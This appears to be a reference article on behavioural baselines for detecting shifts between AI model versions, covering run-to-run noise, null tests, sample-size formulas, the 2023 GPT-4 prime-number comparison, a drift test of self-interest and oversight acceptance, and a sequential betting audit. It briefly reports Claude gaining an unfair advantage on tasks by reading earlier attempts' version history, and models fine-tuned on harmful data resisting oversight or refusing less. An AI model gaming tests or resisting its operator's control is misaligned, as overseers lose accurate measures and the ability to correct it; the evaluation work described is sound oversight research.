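# Behavioural baselines for detecting new failure modes in AI models

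## What a behavioural baseline is

A behavioural baseline is a record of how an AI model behaves over repeated runs of a fixed set of tasks. Developers and outside testers keep these records because models change. A company may train a new version, train an old one further on a narrower set of examples (fine-tuning), or put a different model behind the same product name. Any of these changes can introduce a failure mode, which is a recurring kind of unwanted behaviour rather than a single bad answer, and sometimes it is one that nobody had thought to look for.

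The reference model is the version whose behaviour supplies the baseline, and the candidate model is the later version that testers compare with it. Either can be a checkpoint, a copy that developers save partway through training. The fixed suite is the set of tasks, prompts and scoring rules that testers use on both models. This is like ordinary software testing, except that an unchanged language model can pass a test one day and fail it the next.

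### Behaviour as a distribution

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory the answer never varies.

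In practice, a model's output can still vary between runs at temperature 0. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests into batches slightly change the token probabilities, and one different token changes the probabilities of all the tokens after it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the open model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on the same programming task. The runs matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with a plan to "search" for a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. The first run then searched a single file and produced a broken patch, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, incidentally measures how often outcomes differ in this way. Two of its set-ups used the same model at temperature 0 and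 differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts should have had the same results. On 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), one passed and the other failed.

One pass through a test is therefore a single draw from a distribution, and the distribution is what a baseline has to capture. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give the formal version. Let X be a prompt drawn at random from some set, and let M be the model, which returns an answer M(X) that may differ each time. Let B be the scorer: a rule, a classifier or another model that turns the prompt and the answer into a number between 0 and 1, for instance a degree of toxicity. The baseline is the distribution of

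B(X, M(X)).

Their notation leaves the harness implicit. The harness is the software around a model in a test, including its instructions, tools, limits and sampling settings, and it is important enough to include explicitly as h. The baseline is then the distribution of B(X, M_h(X)), and a candidate M′ must be tested with the same X, B and h to be comparable. A shift is a difference between the baseline distribution and the candidate's. Richter and colleagues also let the tester set a tolerance, which is the largest shift that does not raise an alarm.

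### What has to stay fixed

A usable record includes the exact prompts, the sampling settings, the reasoning setting, the tools and limits, the scorer's version and the number of runs. Changing these details often affects results by more than the shifts testers hope to find. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Devstral-2 on 500 coding tasks, ten times each, and it solved 63.5% of them in one harness and 34.9% in another. A second model, DeepSWE-preview, scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2's score barely changed (63.5% against 63.8%). Because the effect differs between models, testers can't apply a general correction afterwards.

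The reasoning setting is easy to overlook. Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and operators can shorten it or switch it off to save money. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned such a model on medical advice, up to three-quarters of it harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning switched off, its behaviour had plainly shifted. Testers do not always control this setting. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns that some agent tools fix or adjust the amount of reasoning on their own. Hardware and software infrastructure also matters. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), its configuration alone can move coding scores by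 several percentage points.

Scorers and suites change too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench. The scorer had been rejecting "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", some tasks were ambiguous, and others were impossible to reproduce exactly. After these problems were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a suite of tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line, introduced new time and memory limits. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports that the update also revised 20 tasks and removed eight of the original 74, leaving 66. Because of these changes, a score on version 3.0 can't serve as a baseline for version 4.0.

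A fixed harness can also be unfair. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* retells an engineer's story of a newer model that tended to limit the size of its database queries. This avoided a defect in the harness, and most of the model's apparent improvement disappeared once the engineer fixed it. Consistent evaluation practices are "only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute about its 2026 draft guidance.

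### A worked example

For example, a reference model might attempt each task in a suite of 100 ten times, with each attempt scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If it fails ten of the tasks 8 times in 10, fails another ten 2 times in 10, and never fails the remaining 80, it has 100 failures in 1,000 attempts, an average failure rate of 10%. If these observed rates are also the model's true rates, the number of failures in a single pass through the suite has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so most passes will have between 8 and 12 failures.

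*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to one question. The two add up to the total variance. In the example, the total is 0.090 per attempt, of which 0.058 comes from the tasks being unequally hard and 0.032 from the model answering differently each time. As long as the same 100 tasks stay in use, only the second part changes the average from pass to pass. If every pass used 100 new tasks of the same sort, both parts would, and the standard deviation would rise from 1.8 points to 3. In Wang's illustration, which has no randomness in the answers, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. This doesn't show that the second is better, since another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. A baseline can be more precise than an ordinary benchmark score because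 it reuses the same questions, but it supports no claim about questions outside the suite.

Now a candidate arrives.

| Tasks | Reference: failures in 10 runs of each task | Candidate: failures in 10 runs of each task |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 8 | 0 |
| 11–20 | 2 | 0 |
| 21–30 | 0 | 10 |
| 31–100 | 0 | 0 |
| Suite average | 10% | 10% |

The averages are identical and the two models have no failing task in common. Real cases are similar but less extreme. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests how well models operate particle physics software, ran its suite five times on each of ten models. The average score barely moved (a standard deviation of about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task passed in some runs and failed in others. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) found that diffusion language models, an alternative to the usual token-by-token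 design, had nearly the same accuracy under different settings but gave different answers to the same inputs. A baseline should therefore keep the failure rate of every task. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of that rate, since two failures in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

Suppose the tester decides to raise an alarm whenever the candidate fails at least two more tasks per pass than the reference. The false alarm rate is the probability that this happens although nothing has changed. With one pass for each model it is about 28% in this example, which makes the alarm nearly useless. With ten passes each it is under 1%. Power is the probability that the alarm sounds when there is a real shift of a given size. If three further tasks begin to fail every time, one pass each catches the change about 72% of the time and ten passes about 90%. For coding agents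 with typical noise, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that 80% power takes nine runs per agent for a difference of 2 points and 36 runs for 1 point. (The smallest shift that a test finds with such a stated probability is its minimum detectable shift, and comparing two samples of the same unchanged model, a null test, gives a direct check on false alarms.)

Checking each task separately would catch those three immediately, since they go from 0 failures in 10 to 10 in 10. But it also creates a hundred chances of a false alarm, so the threshold for each task has to be stricter.

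### Known failures, rare failures and new ones

Some ways a candidate model can get worse take much more evidence to detect than others. The easiest to catch is a regression on a known failure. For example, someone has seen the model invent a citation and has written tasks that provoke that behaviour. Anthropic recommends that regression suites have a pass rate of nearly 100%, so that any decline is a sign that something is broken.

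A rise in a rare failure is harder to detect. Kaplan asks whether an increase in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% is real. If each rate comes from 1,000 independent attempts, the counts are 4 and 9. An unchanged model with a rate between the two would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about one time in five. With 10,000 attempts each, the counts would be 40 and 90, and hardly anyone would doubt the increase. The scorer knows what to look for in both cases, but 1,000 attempts are too few to show whether the rate has changed.

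More data may not help detect a new kind of failure, because the baseline has no score for it. In some internal tests, Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. The pass rate went up, so a baseline made of pass rates would have recorded this as an improvement in the model.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison of this kind had nearly all of these problems. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered as dated copies. They gave both versions of each model the same prompts. The tasks covered mathematics, sensitive questions, code and visual puzzles, and later opinion surveys and a medical examination. They recorded a main score for each task, the length of the replies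 and how often the two versions gave the same answer.

The paper's widely shared result came from asking the models whether numbers such as 17077 are prime, with an instruction to think step by step. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 of these questions fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got much worse.

All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost everything prime and the June version called almost everything composite. Neither version was really testing for divisors. In one March transcript, the model listed the primes it ought to try and asserted that none of them divided the number, without doing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded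 that the model's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence it had lost a capability.

Chen and colleagues later used 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version. They attribute the drop to the June version no longer following the instruction to reason step by step, as the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. A model that answered "composite" every time would score about as well as the June version. The March version's 84.0% is harder to explain, because Narayanan and Kapoor had found that it answered "prime" just as indiscriminately. The likely reason is that the new set included composites with small factors, which a model can often spot from the last digit, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30. The March version's measured accuracy was therefore 97.6%,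 84.0% or not much better than chance, depending on which numbers were tested.

The comparison detected a real shift, and software built on the March version could well have broken in June, but the shift was mislabelled. When every question in a test suite has the same correct answer, the results cannot distinguish a change of skill from a change of default answer. Anthropic therefore advises including both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not. A commenter in the OpenAI forum thread *Experiencing Decreased Performance with ChatGPT-4* similarly suggested testing about 50 primes and 50 non-primes, 10 to 50 times each, because the researchers seemed to have asked about each number only once.

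The scoring method could also reverse a result. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's replies that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mostly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. When Chen and colleagues stripped the extra text from the same replies, the share rose from 52% to 70%. On the medical examination, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. It is hard to say how much of that was ordinary variation without knowing how often repeated runs of the same GPT-4 version gave different answers. Chen and colleagues did measure this for GPT-3.5 on the opinion survey. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of answers and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, while the March and June versions differed from each other on 27%. This makes the survey result easier to trust than the better-known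 result on primes.

### What to keep in the record

Researchers disagree about what a baseline should consist of. The most common practice is to keep scores for behaviours chosen in advance, such as refusals or toxic replies. Others keep the raw outputs and test whether their distribution has changed, which removes the need to choose a behaviour first. Developers with real users can replay old conversations through a candidate model to test it on prompts people actually sent. Model diffing automatically searches for systematic differences between two models without a list of what to find. Anyone with access to a model's internal states can record those too, since they may change while the answers still look the same. Some testers use a population baseline, drawn from other models or from people, because a model's own past behaviour may be a poor standard.

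## Measuring how much an unchanged model varies

Testers will find differences between the reference model and the candidate whichever of these records they keep, because even two samples from the same model differ. Some researchers therefore hold that a reported shift means nothing until someone has measured how much an unchanged model's results vary on the same test.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, gave the open model Qwen2.5-7B the same 27 mathematical problems twice, with identical settings. It solved 19 the first time and 15 the second. If the second answers had come from a compressed copy of the model, most readers would have blamed the compression for the drop. Kaplan also tested a compressed copy, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, and it solved 18. On a wider set of 40 hard problems, the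 compressed copy had the same result as the original's first run on 35, while the original's second run matched the first on only 31.

That paper dealt with ways of making models cheaper to run. Kaplan's paper on disposition drift, from October 2026, applies the method to behaviour and is the fullest statement of the view. It bases its approach on how a laboratory checks a scale before trusting it. The laboratory weighs the same object twice, then weighs an object of known mass, and finally states the smallest difference the scale can show.

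### How the drift test works

The test covers three behaviours. The self-interest questions test whether a model declines options that would expand its resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task needs. The oversight questions test whether it lets its operator stop or modify it. Each of these two sets has 180 prompts, made from 30 questions with six paraphrases each. The third set is 35 plainly harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench, without paraphrases. A separate model, Llama-3.3-70B, sorts each reply into a category, and one category counts as aligned. The score is the percentage of aligned replies.

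Kaplan ran the test on two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. To create shifts with a known cause, he fine-tuned both on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Every version of each model gave two independently sampled answers to every prompt.

The second sample makes a null test possible and also makes the baseline less noisy. In a pilot for the earlier paper, Kaplan had only one reference answer per prompt. About half the variance in the modified models' scores was common to all of them, because a single poor reference answer made every modified model look better. With two reference answers, the common share fell to 12%. A baseline with one stored answer per prompt has the same weakness, and its errors affect the comparison with every later candidate.

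### Pairing the answers and grouping the questions

Some prompts are harder than others for both models. This variation adds noise if testers compare only the two averages, but much of it cancels if they subtract the reference's score from the candidate's on each prompt and then average the differences. Wang calculates the effect of this pairing for a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. With one answer per problem, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Either pairing or averaging many answers per problem reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

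Paraphrases create a different problem. If a model gives an unusual answer to one wording of a question, it will probably do so for the other five, so six paraphrases carry less information than six separate questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that allows for this. Let d_qi be the candidate's score minus the reference's on paraphrase i of question q, let d̄ be the average of all these differences, and let n be the number of prompts. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured shift and the true one, is then

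SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ_q ( Σ_i (d_qi − d̄) )² ].

The inner sum adds up the deviations within one question before the formula squares them. Deviations in the same direction make the standard error larger, while unrelated ones partly cancel. When every question has the same number of paraphrases, the formula reduces to averaging the differences within each question, taking the standard deviation of the 30 averages, and dividing by √30.

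Kaplan gets the same protection by resampling. A computer draws 30 questions at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers to each question drawn, and recalculates the shift. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

Skipping this step can make a result look far more precise than it is. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found that the correct standard error for an Anthropic model on DROP was three times the naive one. In Kaplan's data, the correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so at worst 180 prompts carried only as much information as 60 independent ones. The software library *evalci* (2026) packages paired and clustered comparisons for language model tests, and the accompanying paper says that every routine in it is decades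 old.

### The null test

The two samples in a null test come from the same distribution, so the expected gap between their scores is zero, and any gap observed is noise. This is true of any scorer, even a biased one, because the bias affects both samples equally.

Kaplan ran this test on 40 configurations, each a model version with particular settings. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, but the differences went both ways and averaged only 0.6. Two of the 40 confidence intervals excluded zero, as expected from a 5% false alarm rate. On oversight, one interval excluded zero, and on harmful requests none did. These results are reassuring, but 40 trials give only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate, since two false alarms are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

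Kaplan also tests positive controls, which are models that ought to show a shift, because a scorer that labelled every reply "aligned" would pass a null test without being able to detect anything. A version of Qwen trained only on harmful medical answers scored 12 points lower on self-interest than one trained only on correct answers, with an interval from 8 to 17. In the earlier paper, Kaplan predicted losses of 0.59 and 1.05 points on a seven-point quality scale for two crude ways of speeding up a model, and measured 1.07 and 1.67. The measured changes matched the predicted direction and order but were much larger, which Kaplan attributes to different sampling settings and the addition of harder problems.

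A fault in the testing software can also look like a change in the model. To catch such faults, Kaplan ran the unchanged model with a more complicated method called speculative decoding. A small model proposes tokens, and the large model accepts or replaces them under a rule that preserves the large model's output distribution. Apart from rounding errors, any change in the scores must therefore come from the software. The check exposed two defects in Kaplan's own code. The equivalent for behavioural baselines would be to run the reference model on any new software the candidate uses.

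Variation that appears only later is the hardest kind to allow for in a stored baseline. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on a second rented server, its self-interest score was 2.8 points lower than on the first, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.6 points. The interval excludes zero, so the comparison showed a difference even though the model had not changed. Two samples taken minutes apart on one machine would not have revealed this, but testers need to be able to use a baseline months later. Kaplan advises running all the versions on the same server, which means rerunning the reference model each time, and that is possible only while someone still has access to it.

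### How much of the noise comes from the scorer

In six self-interest comparisons, the models' own randomness accounted for 73 to 96% of the variability and the scorer for 2 to 16%, though many testers worry most about the scorer because it is usually another language model. Even at 16%, a perfectly consistent scorer would improve precision only about as much as adding six questions to the existing 30. When Kaplan had the scorer label 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time.

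These figures measure inconsistency, but a scorer can also be consistently wrong. Kaplan's scorer had to put every reply into a category, even replies that misunderstood the question and took no position. When he excluded those replies, three marginal results were no longer significant. They included Qwen's apparent 5-point improvement after harmless fine-tuning and the difference between the two servers, which shrank from 2.8 points to 0.3. Asking more questions would not have corrected either of these results.

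### The smallest shift a test can find

Kaplan defines the minimum detectable shift as

minimum detectable shift = 2.8 × SE.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A result must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. If the true shift were exactly that large, random variation would put half of all results below this threshold, so the true shift must be 0.84 standard errors larger for 80% of results to exceed it. The minimum detectable shift is 16% larger for 90% power than for 80%.

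| Comparison (minimum detectable shift, in percentage points) | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful training data against none | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful training data against none | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: harmless fine-tuning against no fine-tuning | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama: harmless fine-tuning against no fine-tuning | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

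Across all the comparisons Kaplan lists, the self-interest figure runs from 2.5 to 10.8 points. The same 30 questions give more precise results for some models than for others because the models differ in how often they give the aligned answer. Qwen with reasoning on gives it about 95% of the time, so its answers vary far less than Llama's, which are aligned about 63% of the time. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so a tester would need 30 × (10.8/5)², or about 140 questions, to detect a 5-point shift in Llama.

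The harmful-request column should worry anyone who relies on short safety benchmarks, because a test with 35 requests would usually miss a 10-point fall in the refusal rate.

Testers can also ask each question more often. Miller's formula shows what that buys:

minimum detectable shift = 2.8 × √[ (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n ].

Here n is the number of independent questions, K_A and K_B are the numbers of times each model answers each question, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of those repeated answers. ω² measures how much the true shift differs from one question to the next, and repeated answers don't reduce it. In Miller's example, with 198 questions, raising both K_A and K_B from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable shift from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited repetition would lower it only to about 6.6.

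Testers need to include ω² when they generalise to similar questions, but they can leave it out for a claim about these 198 questions alone, in which case the minimum detectable shift with ten answers per question is 3.6 points. They can't estimate ω² from the null test, because a model's true difference from itself is zero on every question. In Kaplan's comparisons, real differences between questions accounted for up to 25% of the variability.

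Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions correctly with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, it gets every question with a probability above one half right and every other question wrong. This removes the randomness in each answer but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions doesn't reduce that variance. A baseline measured at temperature 0 also misses some real changes. If the probability of a wrong answer rises from 10% to 40%, the most likely answer is still the right one, so the test shows no difference.

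### Telling 0.4% from 0.9%

The arithmetic is harshest for rare failures. After fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, some models begin to misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Published rates for open models are often below 1%. To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂ with 80% power, each model must supply

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

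independent replies. With p₁ = 0.004 and p₂ = 0.009, this is 7.85 × 0.0129 / 0.000025, or about 4,050. Kaplan gives the figure as about 4,000. At that size, one model would produce roughly 16 bad replies and the other 36. With 1,000 replies per model, the rate would have to rise from 0.4% to about 1.7% before the test had the same chance of noticing.

This calculation assumes that the replies are independent. If correlation between replies triples the variance, as it did in Kaplan's worst case, the requirement rises to about 12,000. Kaplan also points to a well-known study by Betley and colleagues that used eight questions. Thousands of replies can show precisely how a model answers those eight questions, but for any broader claim the sample size is still eight.

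### What a result of "no shift" is worth

A test that finds nothing may have compared two similar models, or it may have been too small. An equivalence bound separates these cases. Kaplan takes the 90% confidence interval for the shift, from L to U, and finds the smallest range around zero that contains all of it:

equivalence bound = the larger of |L| and |U|, or roughly |d̄| + 1.645 × SE.

(The interval is 90% because the tester makes two claims, that the shift is not larger than the bound and not smaller than its negative, and tests each at the 5% level.)

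With reasoning on, the Qwen version trained on 75% harmful answers scored 1.2 points lower on self-interest than the version trained on none (90% interval −2.9 to +0.9). With reasoning off, the version trained on 25% harmful answers scored 4.7 points lower (−9.2 to +0.3). Neither shift was significant, but the first interval rules out a drop of more than about 3 points, while the second allows one of about 9. The 3-point bound holds only for the configuration that Kaplan tested, since the 75% version had shifted by 30 points with reasoning off.

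If a developer ships whenever a test finds no significant shift, a smaller and noisier test makes it easier to ship. Requiring the developer to show that the whole interval lies inside a tolerance reverses this incentive, because noise widens the interval. The developer has to set the tolerance before the test, or they can choose one that fits the result. Kaplan set a bound of 0.3 rating points in advance for the paper on compression. The October paper compares its bounds with a range of ±5 points that guided the planning of the experiments, but Kaplan had not set that range as a formal bound before the measurements.

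### Choosing the reference model

Kaplan's main comparisons are between a model fine-tuned on harmful content and a copy fine-tuned for the same length of time on the same 6,000 questions, with correct answers only. The two copies differ only in the harmful content, so a difference between them shows the effect of that content. Using the model before fine-tuning, the more obvious reference, would mix in the effects of fine-tuning in general.

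The refusal rates show why the choice of baseline matters. With reasoning on, the unmodified Qwen refused 87% of the harmful requests, the harmlessly trained copy 79%, and the copy trained on harmful answers 62%. Training on harmful answers appears to have lowered the refusal rate by 25 points compared with the unmodified model, but by only 16 compared with the harmlessly trained copy. The other 9 points came from fine-tuning itself, though a difference of that size is within the noise on 35 requests. Harmless training lowered refusal rates more in other cases, by 19 points for Llama and 31 for Qwen with reasoning off, although Kaplan had not planned these comparisons in advance.

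For someone deciding whether to deploy the model, those 31 points are the main result, because the public will use the fine-tuned model. A business that compared only the two fine-tuned copies would miss that its good training data had weakened refusals. Kaplan's procedure for practitioners therefore has an organisation fine-tune twice, with and without the questionable data, and test both copies alongside the unmodified model. Only the party that does the training can follow this procedure. A customer whose provider has updated a model cannot make the comparison copy, so it can learn that behaviour shifted but not which part of the update caused it.

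### How far Kaplan's evidence reaches

The evidence for this test comes from the first version of a paper by one author. It covers three behaviours in a chat format, in two open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Most of the fine-tuned versions come from a single training run. The check on the scorer relied mainly on an AI assistant, which labelled 60 replies. Kaplan labelled 20 of them.

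The shifts were also deliberate. Kaplan knew what training data had caused them, and he chose to test self-interest and oversight because both had changed a lot in a preliminary run. In that run, Qwen's combined score across seven behaviours fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while its self-interest score fell by about 18. Kaplan wrote new questions before the main experiments, so the later results don't just repeat a chance result from the preliminary run. Still, nobody will have this kind of advance information about an ordinary update from a provider, and Kaplan tested no such updates. Although the formulas apply to any model, the figure of 3 to 11 points is specific to the models and questions he used.

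The principle that a shift means nothing without a null test is persuasive for differences of a few points, which are what most comparisons of successive models report. But some shifts are far too large to be noise. When GPT-4 went from labelling nearly every number prime to labelling nearly every number composite, nobody needed a second run of the March version to see that something had changed. The open question was what had changed, and a null test could not have answered it.

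### Agents

Kaplan's prompts each ask for one reply, whereas an agent works through many steps, and two runs can diverge at any of them. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how soon this happens on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. For the model DeepSWE-preview at its usual temperature, half of all pairs of runs had diverged by the fifth token. At temperature 0, half had diverged by the 56th token, which is still very early in a long session.

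The study ran twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each, for 60,000 attempts in total. Within one combination, the best and the worst of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread for any model, and sometimes increased it. To find out how many runs a comparison needs, Bjarnason and colleagues use the formula

n ≥ 2 × [ (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ ]²,

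where Δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the whole-suite score from run to run. The lowest σ they observed was 0.7 points, the median 1.5 and the highest 1.8.

| Difference to detect | Runs per agent, σ = 0.7 | Runs per agent, σ = 1.5 | Runs per agent, σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

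The precision at the top of the table requires 36 runs for each of two agents, or 36,000 attempts in total, which would use about 15 billion tokens at the study's average consumption. The figures hold only for these 500 tasks, because σ does not include variation from the choice of tasks.

An agent's total score can also stay steady while its results on single tasks change. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran one unchanged coding agent five times. They used GLM-5.1, a mid-range model that they expected to be unsteady, on 16 scenarios with two simulated users each, one neutral and one rude. The overall quality score barely moved, with a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. Yet of the 32 combinations of scenario and user, only 15 passed the objective checks every time and one failed every time. The other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.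 On average, two runs gave different results on about eight of the 32 combinations, so a developer comparing nightly runs would see about that many changes even if the agent had stayed the same.

Agents that operate graphical interfaces show the same pattern. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but the result changed on 17.3% of the tasks, with about 24 new failures and 24 new successes.

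An agent's variability depends on the model as well as the tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports repeated runs of 50 tasks under the same conditions, in which results varied on 18% of tasks for the steadiest model, GPT-Sol, and 46% for Sonnet. A candidate can therefore be noisier than its reference, so testers have to run the null test on both. The measured variability also differed between series. In a separate series on 87 tasks, from which the 50 came, Sonnet's results varied on only 25.3%. At that rate, a random selection of 50 tasks would have contained about 13 unstable ones, compared with the 23 found in the 50-task series.

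Most of Sonnet's variation came from a minority of tasks, and the typical task hardly varied. Testers can therefore save money by repeating the unstable tasks most often. But a few runs are not enough to show that the other tasks are stable. Five passes in five runs are compatible with a true pass rate as low as 48%, so some of the 15 combinations that GLM-5.1 always passed may be unstable too.

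## Testing new versions and checkpoints against the old model

An ordinary 5% test has a 5% false alarm rate only if the tester decides in advance how many answers to collect and looks at the result once. Developers usually try a candidate on a hundred prompts and, if the result is unclear, run a hundred more. Each look adds another chance that noise alone will cross the threshold. If a tester applies the same 5% test at five equally spaced points in a growing sample, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%, and it keeps rising towards 100% as looks are added. Nightly tests on fresh answers are worse because each night's result is independent, so ten nights give about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

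The tester could wait until the end to look at the results, but would then have to collect the whole sample even when the first fifty answers show an obvious change. Richter and colleagues designed their audit so that a tester can check the results after every answer and stop at any time, and the false alarm rate still stays below the stated limit.

### How the betting audit works

The audit gives each new prompt to both models and scores the two answers, for example for toxicity. The null hypothesis is

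D(P, P′) ≤ ε,

where P and P′ are the distributions of the reference's and the candidate's scores, D is a distance between them, and ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0, any change counts.

Evidence against the null hypothesis takes the form of winnings. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of money and bets that the two models' scores differ. A small neural network, φ, chooses the bets. It turns a score into a number between −½ and ½, and it learns from earlier prompts to give higher numbers to scores typical of the reference and lower ones to scores typical of the candidate. If b is the reference's score on the new prompt and b′ the candidate's, the betting score is

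S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

and the audit multiplies the bettor's wealth W by S. The network trains on a pair of scores only after the audit has settled the bet on it, much as a gambler has to place a stake before the wheel stops.

If nothing has changed, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average whatever the network has learned, so with ε = 0 the wealth neither grows nor shrinks on average. If the models differ by no more than ε, the average of S is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1. No betting strategy can then make money on average. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 says that such wealth has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. The audit therefore raises the alarm when

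W ≥ 1/α.

The word "ever" in Ville's result is what makes repeated looks harmless.

At α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. If the wealth grows by a factor of 1.1 per round, it reaches 19.2 after 31 rounds and 21.1 after 32, so the alarm sounds in round 32. The 1.1 has to be a geometric mean. Factors that alternate between 1.5 and 0.7 have an arithmetic mean of 1.1, but each pair multiplies the wealth by only 1.05, so the alarm takes more than 100 rounds. A tolerance of ε = 0.076 also delays the alarm, from round 32 to round 156, because dividing by e^ε reduces each factor of 1.1 to about 1.02.

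Because φ can be any function a small network can learn, the audit detects changes that don't affect the average score. Suppose every answer from the reference scores 0.1 for toxicity, while nine in ten of the candidate's answers score 0 and the rest score 1. The averages match, but the network soon learns to bet on the extreme scores.

The audit, however, uses only scores and not the prompts they belong to, so it has no basis for flagging a change if two models fail equally often but on different tasks. It also never returns a finding that nothing has shifted.

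### What the audit found on Llama, Gemma and Mistral

The experiments, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, used Llama 3, Gemma 1.1 and Mistral 7B, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that are now several generations old. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned each on 50,000 harmful replies and saved ten checkpoints along the way. They then compared each checkpoint with its original on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and scored the outputs with a commercial toxicity classifier.

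With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the audit detected almost 80% of the changes even in the Llama checkpoints closest to the original. It needed fewer prompts for checkpoints that had moved further. When the two sets of answers came from the same original model, false alarms stayed below 5%. The researchers also compared each altered Llama checkpoint with itself 24 times. Nine produced no false alarms, and one produced them in two of its 24 runs (8%).

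With random errors added to the toxicity scores, the audit needed more prompts, but its detection rates eventually reached the same level as without them. A scorer that is consistently too high or too low does little harm, because the network can learn to compensate.

The reason to prefer the betting audit to repeated ordinary tests is Ville's theorem, since a direct comparison found only a small difference in false alarms. Richter and colleagues applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, after every batch of 25 prompts. It gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs for Llama, 8.3% for Gemma and none for Mistral, while the audit's rates were 4.2%, 0% and 0%. With 24 runs per model, the differences amount to one run for Llama and two for Gemma.

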